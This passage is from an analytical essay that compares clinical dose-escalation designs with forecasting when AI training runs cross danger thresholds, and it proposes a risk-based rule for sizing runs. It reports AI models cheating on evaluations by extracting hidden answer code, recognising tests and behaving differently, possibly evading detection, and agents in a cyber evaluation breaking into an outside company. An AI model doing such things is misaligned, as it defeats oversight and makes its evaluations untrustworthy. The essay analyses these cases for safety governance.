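−ln *Q*(*n*) = *k* ÷ *n*ˢ,

where *k* and *s* are numbers to fit. It has the same shape as the direct formula for forecasting test scores, with queries in place of training compute. It comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, although that theory also allows two other shapes.

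In an invented example, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability, *Q*, of one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. This means −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and each further tenfold increase in queries cuts the remaining value by a third. The forecast *Q* for the riskiest query is 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

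Jones and colleagues fit the formula to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They tested it on requests to Claude models for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries.

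To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the method predicted correctly 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation needed to measure how likely a single query is to produce a harmful answer. Its method samples answers from a version of the model steered towards harm, then weights each answer by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the steered version.

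Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries and assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries. People who try to misuse a model change their approach when it fails, so real queries may be more likely to elicit harmful outputs. Jones and colleagues also did not estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts. Because the forecasts extrapolate to more queries rather than more training compute, evaluators would have to measure the elicitation probabilities again for the next model.

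### Scores instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no result is even less useful for learning about the next AI model than for learning about higher doses in medicine. When three patients take a low dose without a DLT, the estimated risk also falls at much higher doses. A reliable finding that a model has not crossed a capability threshold rules out any γ below that model's compute. But it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the higher values, because the result would have been the same whether γ was twice the model's compute or a thousand times it. A graded score can help distinguish these cases.

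Some dose-finding designs already use graded outcomes. Tighiouart and Rogatko designed a trial of DZ-002, a drug for advanced solid tumours and lymphoma, with two linked curves:

- ln(odds of a moderate or worse side effect) = *u*₁ + *βx*
- ln(odds of a DLT) = *u*₂ + *βx*

Here *x* is the dose. Both curves have the same slope *β*, so a moderate side effect also changes the estimated risk of a DLT. The first patient receives 0.8 mg/kg. If that patient has at most a mild side effect, the second patient receives 1.6 mg/kg. The EWOC calculation gives a much higher dose, but the FDA did not allow the dose to more than double. If the first patient has a moderate side effect, the second receives 1.2 mg/kg.

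In simulations with a true MTD of 12.4 mg, 23% of patients received an overdose when 30% of patients at the lowest dose had moderate or worse side effects, and 17% did when 80% had them. The warning sign helped modestly, but the simulated patients followed exactly the curves that the design assumed. A drug that causes severe side effects without causing milder ones first would give no such warning.

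AI evaluators can likewise give partial credit for each step a model completes in a long task. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, says that some developers have begun to explore such scoring because it might give earlier signals. It also warns that near a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could mean real progress towards danger, so equal gains in score may not move a model the same distance towards γ.

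In the most realistic tests, evaluators are limited to sample sizes like those of clinical trials. Each participant in an uplift study, for example, takes time and money. If none of 30 novices succeeded with the model's help, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 9.5%, no matter how many questions the model had answered in other tests.

### Tests during a run

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. They can test these **checkpoints** before the run is complete and stop it if the results look dangerous. A checkpoint at a tenth of the planned compute is one order of magnitude from the end, and one at the halfway point is only 0.3 orders of magnitude away.

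Testing several checkpoints from one training run resembles raising the dose within one patient. The doctor gets several results, but they all reflect that patient's tolerance, and a side effect after the third dose may be due partly to the first two. The checkpoints likewise share a random seed, so ten of them still count as one run in the variance formula.

An unfinished checkpoint's performance can also understate the final model's by more than the difference in compute suggests. Developers usually make large updates to the parameters for most of the run and smaller ones towards the end. Large updates overshoot the best values, which keeps the loss higher, and it drops as the updates shrink. A halfway checkpoint has not yet had that drop, so it tends to do worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. Some developers also save their best data for the end of the run. The checkpoint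 has not yet had reinforcement learning or the other training that follows pre-training, either.

A developer who treated a checkpoint as a finished model of that size would therefore tend to overestimate γ. One remedy is to copy the checkpoint, finish the copy with small updates and a short round of later training, and test the result. This takes extra compute, and the short round may not achieve as much as the full one. The Frontier Model Forum calls methods that rely on testing checkpoints "not yet reliable" and says that predicting final abilities from early ones is challenging.

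Frequent testing is also slow, because the model has to write out its answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from a checkpoint's internal state the chance that it would solve a given problem. This cut the time for a test of OLMo3-7B from about an hour to three minutes, and a network trained on an early checkpoint could also make predictions for later ones. For one checkpoint, the best version had an average **AUROC** of 0.79 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.58 for predictions based on the loss. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a problem the model solves above one the model fails, and guessing scores 0.5.

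Ranking problems correctly is easier than getting the overall score right, and the network still needs the later checkpoint to produce any estimate for it. The network lets a developer test more often during the run, but does not predict how the run will end.

### Misread results

All these calculations assume that someone recorded the outcome correctly. A trial of rViscumin, a plant protein tested against solid tumours, shows how much can depend on one record. According to Wheeler and colleagues, the investigators had a target of 20% and treated one patient at a time. The first ten patients received rising doses from 10 to 3,200 ng per kilogram without even a moderate side effect. The eleventh, at 4,000 ng, had severe fatigue, which counted as a DLT, and the investigators then began using the CRM to choose doses.

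The twenty-sixth patient had a DLT at 4,800 ng. When the safety committee met to choose the next dose, it decided that the eleventh patient's fatigue, which had passed within a day, had not been a DLT after all. With that change, the model estimated a 21% risk at 5,600 ng, and the twenty-seventh patient received that dose. So the dose rose directly after a DLT, which Faries's rule forbids.

The trial's definition exempted only nausea, vomiting and fever that doctors could quickly control. The committee may have been right about the fatigue, but it reopened the case when it already had a dose to choose. The trial's eventual MTD was 5,600 ng, with an estimated risk of 16% and a 95% interval from 6 to 44%.

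With so few observations, one changed record can matter more than the choice of design, and EWOC limits the risk of each step only if the recorded outcomes are right. In the hand-worked example, one of three patients had a DLT at dose 3. If a committee had reclassified it as not dose-limiting, the probability that dose 4 was an overdose would have fallen from 37% to 7%. EWOC would then have given the next cohort dose 4 instead of dose 2, and the CRM would have chosen dose 5 instead of dose 4.

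AI evaluators can ask thousands of questions and still have the same problem, because one scoring decision can affect many answers at once. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

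| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If a developer had set a threshold at 50 hours, the model would have fallen below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR published all three figures but considered none of them robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

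A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models could tell tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive models. When evaluators asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned the test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting such remarks would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

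Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, and Donnelly and colleagues cite some studies that found large effects and others that found small ones. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Part of that gap could arise because the danger is most obvious in the scenes that look most like tests, and *SayDo* found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. But if the gap carries over to real use, asking 10,000 more questions in the same kind of test would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, which would still differ from the rate in real use.

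When patients have fewer side effects, doctors can usually take that as a good sign. METR, however, writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

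## Setting the size of the next training run by the risk of crossing a threshold

Once evaluators have tested a model, the developer has to decide how much compute to use for the next one. Several AI companies have published rules that mention increases in compute, but the rules mostly determine when to test a model, not how large a model to train.

### Testing at fixed multiples of compute

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the measures for containing it. It also said it was unclear how much more scaling would create a significant risk of catastrophe. The policy included a sixfold scaling buffer, so a model that passed its tests should still be below the threshold if trained with six times as much **effective compute**. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra operations, so a method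 that gets the same result from a third of the operations triples the effective compute of a run.

In an October 2024 entry in its policy log (2026), Anthropic admits that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. In one area it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but wrote that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

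According to METR's survey of safety policies, Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it had no precise way to measure them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an early version of OpenAI's policy that called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Naver, a South Korean company, tests its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold.

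A fixed multiple doesn't account for how close the threshold is. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* makes the related objection that a model's risks could change between one test and the next, within a threefold increase in compute or less. It gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase.

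The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July times risk assessments by the calendar and the company's judgement. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The timing rules include no multiple of compute, so Anthropic doesn't have to defend an arbitrary number, but outsiders also have no number to check.

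### Forecasts before a run

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, comes closest to a rule for the size of a run. Under it, a developer would fit scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed each threshold. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer would write a "pre-scaleup safety case" explaining how much more scaling it believed was safe. A third party would have to approve the case, and the developer would halt any training that went beyond it. The developer would also repeat the full set of tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months.

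The template doesn't specify how sure the developer has to be that a run won't cross a threshold. Two developers with the same forecast could write safety cases for runs of very different sizes, one accepting a 1% chance of crossing a threshold and the other 30%.

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in METR's survey, developers must run light tests at trigger points, which they may define by time or training compute, among other things. They must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be, the developer must act before proceeding. Judging what is foreseeable requires a forecast, but this wording, too, sets no probability at which a risk becomes foreseeable.

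In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That definition suits a finished system that engineers can inspect, but a case for continuing a training run concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to include a forecast of what further training will produce. The published forecasts for reinforcement learning extend only two or three times beyond the data.

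OpenAI's existing rules mostly apply after the size of a training run has been set. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under EU and Californian law, applies its risk process to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The company's separate *Preparedness Framework* allows an earlier check. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will select a checkpoint to assess.

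### Did OpenAI forecast Astra's rating?

This framework's highest level, Critical, covers abilities that create a new kind of threat of severe harm, and it requires safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach this level in cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it.

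The August statement came before the release, but OpenAI was already working with Astra internally, so the statement was an early assessment of an existing model rather than a forecast about a planned run. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had set out a plan to register capability forecasts before large runs, but the company does not appear to have published an earlier forecast of Astra's rating. It may have made one privately. With 25 days' notice, a company can restrict a release, but it can't add safeguards to development work already done.

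Anthropic has gone further in acting on a forecast. Its 2026 policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company counts this threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share prospectus, amended by Anthropic on 10 November 2026, in which the company says it has met the threshold based on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed in current ones. A document published a day earlier with its newest model says that model probably has not met the threshold.

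In this case the forecast counted as a crossing, so the company did not have to wait for a test result. But the threshold concerns the pace of a whole company's research, so it doesn't correspond to any single amount of training compute. A rule for setting the size of a run works better for thresholds that a particular model can cross, such as the ability to help with biological weapons.

### A rule for the size of the step

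No published proposal appears to apply escalation with overdose control (EWOC) to training runs. The rule below is therefore an illustration, and all the forecasts in it are invented. It sets the compute *C* of the next run so that

P(γ < *C*, given the data) = α,

where γ is the threshold compute and α is the chance of crossing that the developer will accept. The developer trains at the α-quantile of its posterior for γ, just as an EWOC trial chooses a dose.

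It is easiest to measure everything in orders of magnitude above the last model. If the posterior for γ is then a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest permitted step is

step = μ − *z*σ,

where *z* is 1.28 for an α of 0.10, 2.33 for 0.01 and 3.09 for 0.001.

Suppose a developer's forecast for γ is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer's best guess is that a model trained with about 32 times the compute of the last one would cross the threshold, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between 10 and 100 times. With α at 0.10, the next step is 1.5 − 1.28 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86 orders of magnitude, or 7.2 times the compute of the last model.

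The developer trains this model, and tests show that it is below the threshold. Its scores also help show how far below. Suppose these results change the forecast to 1.6 orders of magnitude, still measured from the original model, and reduce the standard deviation to 0.2. The new limit is 1.6 − 1.28 × 0.2 ≈ 1.34. The model just trained is already 0.86 orders of magnitude above the original, so the next step can be 0.48 orders of magnitude, which makes the next run about 3 times as large as the last.

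Reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.2 takes a very informative run. By Bayes' rule for bell-shaped curves, the new evidence alone would have to estimate γ with a standard deviation of about 0.22 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.7 in either direction. Chance differences between training runs account for some of the uncertainty this allows. If scores vary by 5 points from run to run and rise by 40 points per order of magnitude, as in two earlier invented examples, these differences alone add an uncertainty of about 0.13 orders of magnitude. The developer would also have to know which score corresponds to the threshold.

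If the developer learned only that the first run had not crossed the threshold, it would keep its original curve and remove everything below 0.86. The next three steps would then be factors of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3. Better evidence allows larger steps at the same risk, so the rule gives a developer a reason to invest in graded tests.

A developer that always quadrupled its compute would face very different risks over the same three runs. The table uses the first forecast for the first run and the revised forecast for the other two. It assumes that the developer learns only that the second run did not cross the threshold. Compute is relative to the original model.

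| Run | Compute with fixed fourfold steps | Risk of crossing | Compute with α at 0.10 | Risk of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 3.6% | 7.2 times | 10% |
| 2 | 16 times | 2.4% | 22 times | 10% |
| 3 | 64 times | 85% | 27 times | 10% |

The α rule allows more risk than the fixed rule on the first two runs and far less on the third. By then the developer expects the threshold at about 40 times the original compute, and a fixed fourfold step goes past it. Anthropic never used its fourfold multiple to decide the size of a run. A developer could also stop partway through the third run to test a checkpoint, but if it plans and pays for the whole run in advance, it will be under pressure to finish.

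The forecast used to choose the first step also extends further than the step itself. The developer must locate a threshold about 32 times beyond its last model, while the direct forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues extended at most 6.7 times beyond their data.

### Breaks and very costly mistakes

A bell-shaped forecast assumes that the fitted trend continues. Suppose the developer allows a 15% chance of a break that could put the threshold anywhere in the next 1.5 orders of magnitude, with every point equally likely. This is a robust mixture prior with a weight of 0.85 on the fitted curve. The chance that a step of *x* orders of magnitude crosses the threshold is then

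0.85 × (chance under the fitted curve) + 0.15 × *x*/1.5.

With α at 0.10, the first step falls from 7.2 times to 4.4 times, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the break. The risk from a fourfold step rises from 3.6% to 9.1%.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists, among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models, that the models' capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

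An α of 0.10 may also be too lenient. Under EWOC's loss function, it means overshooting is nine times as bad as undershooting by the same distance. That might be reasonable if crossing the threshold meant an expensive delay while the developer improved its security. If crossing could lead to a catastrophe, a developer might consider overshooting 999 times as bad, which gives an α of 0.001. The next table shows the largest first step for several values of α, with the forecast at 1.5 throughout.

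| α | How much worse overshooting is | Standard deviation 0.5 | The same, with a 15% chance of a break | Standard deviation 0.2 | The same, with a 15% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 times | 15 times | 11 times | 23 times | 19 times |
| 0.10 | 9 times | 7.2 times | 4.4 times | 18 times | 9.3 times |
| 0.01 | 99 times | 2.2 times | 1.2 times | 11 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.001 | 999 times | no step | no step | 7.6 times | 1.02 times |

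With α at 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the rule permits no increase in compute, because the chance that the threshold lies below the last model's compute is already slightly above 0.1%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 would permit a 7.6-fold increase, but only if the developer can ignore breaks. With a 15% chance of a break, the smaller standard deviation permits only 2% more compute. To increase compute fourfold, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a break to about 0.25%.

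More small runs may not help with this, and the rule forbids the larger run that could, so a very cautious developer can get stuck. A dose-finding trial avoids this problem because it allows a substantial chance of harm to each patient, and results from the first few patients can show that the prior was wrong.

Under METR's template, a developer behind the leaders can also argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of another model that evaluators have already tested. If a competitor has trained a model ten times as large and thorough tests have found it safely below the threshold, a break within that range becomes much less likely. This comparison helps only if the two companies use similar methods, and it doesn't help the leading company.

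### How much the prior decides

Critics could object that the α rule merely turns the developer's opinion into a number. Before the first large run, this is mostly true. The following steps all have α at 0.10 and no allowance for a break:

| Forecast for γ | Standard deviation | First step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.2 times |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 23 times |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 15 times |

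Moving the forecast by half an order of magnitude changes the step by a factor of about three. Overconfidence is nearly as harmful. If a developer claims a standard deviation of 0.25 when 0.5 would be right, it takes a 15-fold step believing the risk of crossing the threshold is 10%, when it is really 26%.

Experts do make errors of this kind, even when forecasting only a year ahead. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times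 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

A developer also has a commercial interest in its own forecast, because an optimistic prior permits a larger run. Few outsiders can see the data behind that prior. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the 2026 policy, praises the transparency of the new risk reports but says they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

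Independent reviewers can help if they get access. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its study, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of unpublished evidence.

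In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Reviewers and developers who disagree about whether existing models have crossed a threshold will probably disagree about the next run as well.

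The rule can combine forecasts from different people. Suppose a developer puts γ at 2.0 and an auditor puts it at 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule allows a step of 23 times under the developer's forecast alone and 2.3 times under the auditor's. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives a step of 3.8 times, much closer to the auditor's figure. Using the midpoint of the two forecasts with the same standard deviation would give 7.2 times, but that treats the disagreement as resolved.

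Both sides could also register their forecasts before each run, so that the side with the better record gets more weight later. Large runs are too rare for this to work quickly. Forecasts of ordinary test scores would provide more cases to check, although a forecaster who predicts those well may still be wrong about dangerous abilities.

None of this makes the α rule worse than a fixed multiple. Anyone who allows a fourfold step also has a view on where the threshold is, and the α rule requires them to state it.

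### Better methods on the same compute

A 7.2-fold increase in training compute is safe only if the next model uses the same training method as the small runs behind the forecast. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an example in which training compute triples and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, so effective compute increases ninefold. With the same algorithmic improvement, a developer limited to a 7.2-fold increase in effective compute could raise its actual compute only 2.4-fold.

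This correction requires an estimate of how much better the new method is, and an advantage measured in small models may shrink or grow in large ones. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude, the uncertainty about γ in the second step of the example rises from 0.2 to about 0.28, and that step shrinks from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2.4.

When methods improve quickly, a threshold can also come within reach without any increase in compute. In Anthropic's example, the ninefold increase is a normal year's progress, so "double the rate of progress" means two such increases in one year, or 81-fold. If compute still only triples in that year, algorithms have to provide the other factor of 27.

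A model trained with the same compute as the last one could then reach a threshold 1.5 orders of magnitude away after about 13 months, compared with more than three years at the normal rate of algorithmic progress. The Indian Express quotes METR as being confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and METR attributes most of it to AI. These time estimates are only illustrative because METR measured benchmark scores, which do not convert neatly into effective compute.

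Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raises a broader version of the problem. Laws such as the EU's AI Act presume that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such thresholds make sense if new abilities come mainly from larger training runs. They work less well if developers get better results by letting models reason for longer before answering, which takes more compute during use but not necessarily during training. Caputo also suggests that the gains from scaling up pre-training might be running out, but his legal argument does not depend on that prediction, because compute thresholds become less accurate whenever other methods contribute a large share of progress.

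The α rule has the same weakness. To define γ properly, a developer would have to state how long the model may reason and which tools it may use, and choose the best set-up a capable attacker could build. If someone later finds a better set-up, the developer has to re-estimate γ before the next run and retest the models it already has.

### Risk over many steps

A developer that repeatedly accepts a 10% risk will probably cross the threshold before long. The chance of at least one crossing in ten steps is

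1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

This assumes that the developer's probabilities are right and that each 10% is the risk given that no earlier run has crossed the threshold. To keep the total risk at 10% over ten steps, the developer would have to limit the risk of each step to about 1%. In the original example, this limit reduces the first step from 7.2 to 2.2 times.

The total risk rises because the rule allows another 10% risk after every uneventful run, not because the increase is split into smaller runs. If the developer learned only whether each run passed or failed, a total increase of 7.2 times would carry a 10% risk whether it took one run or ten. With the same information, ten steps that each carried a 10% risk would take the developer to about 50 times the original compute, beyond its own best guess for the threshold.

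The risk of crossing at least one threshold also grows with the number of thresholds. A developer might have one each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. If it limits the risk for each to 10% and the three are independent, the chance that the next run crosses at least one is 27%. To keep the total at 10%, it could allow 3.3% for each. If the forecast is the same for all three, the next run could then be 3.8 times the size of the last.

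Other developers add to the total risk. If five companies each take one step at 10% and their risks are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one crosses the threshold. Their errors are probably not independent, because they use similar methods and may all overlook the same break. Correlated errors make it less likely that any company crosses, but more likely that several cross at once.

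In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that a single company can make the world less safe by pausing, since developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. If so, undershooting is more harmful, which justifies a larger α in the rule. The argument has some merit, but every company in the race can use it, and if they all choose a larger α, the combined risk rises. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying it will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

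A limit on total risk can be temporary. Under METR's template, a developer may cross a threshold only once the necessary protections are in place. A developer could therefore limit its total risk of crossing the threshold to, say, 10% until its safeguards are ready. After that, γ would apply to the next threshold for which it lacks safeguards.

### When a crossing can be contained

A dose-limiting toxicity has already harmed the patient when a doctor records it, but a model that crosses a threshold may harm nobody if the developer finds the ability in testing and keeps the model secure. On this view, setting α at 0.001 for crossing is far too strict because it treats every crossing as a catastrophe.

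Anthropic's first policy distinguished deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which arise from merely having it, since someone might steal it or it might escape during internal use. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause avoids many deployment risks but leaves the containment risks in place.

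An unreleased model can also have large effects inside the company. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR measured came from models Anthropic had not released. For a threshold on automated research, internal use is the main danger.

The rule can take containment into account by limiting the chance of harm instead of the chance of crossing:

chance of harm = chance of crossing × chance that containment fails after a crossing.

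Suppose a developer wants the chance of harm from the next run to be no more than 0.1%, and believes containment would fail in 5% of crossings. It can accept a 2% chance of crossing the threshold. With a forecast of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the next run can be 3 times the size of the last, whereas without containment the rule permitted no increase. A 15% chance of a break would reduce the multiple to about 1.5.

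The 5% chance that containment fails after a crossing is as hard to justify as any other part of the forecast. Testing can cause harm. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the previous month. Containment is also most likely to fail when a crossing comes as a surprise, because the developer will have built its security for a weaker model. If containment failed after 20% of crossings instead of 5%, the developer could accept only a 0.5% chance of crossing, and the step would shrink from 3 times to 1.6 times.
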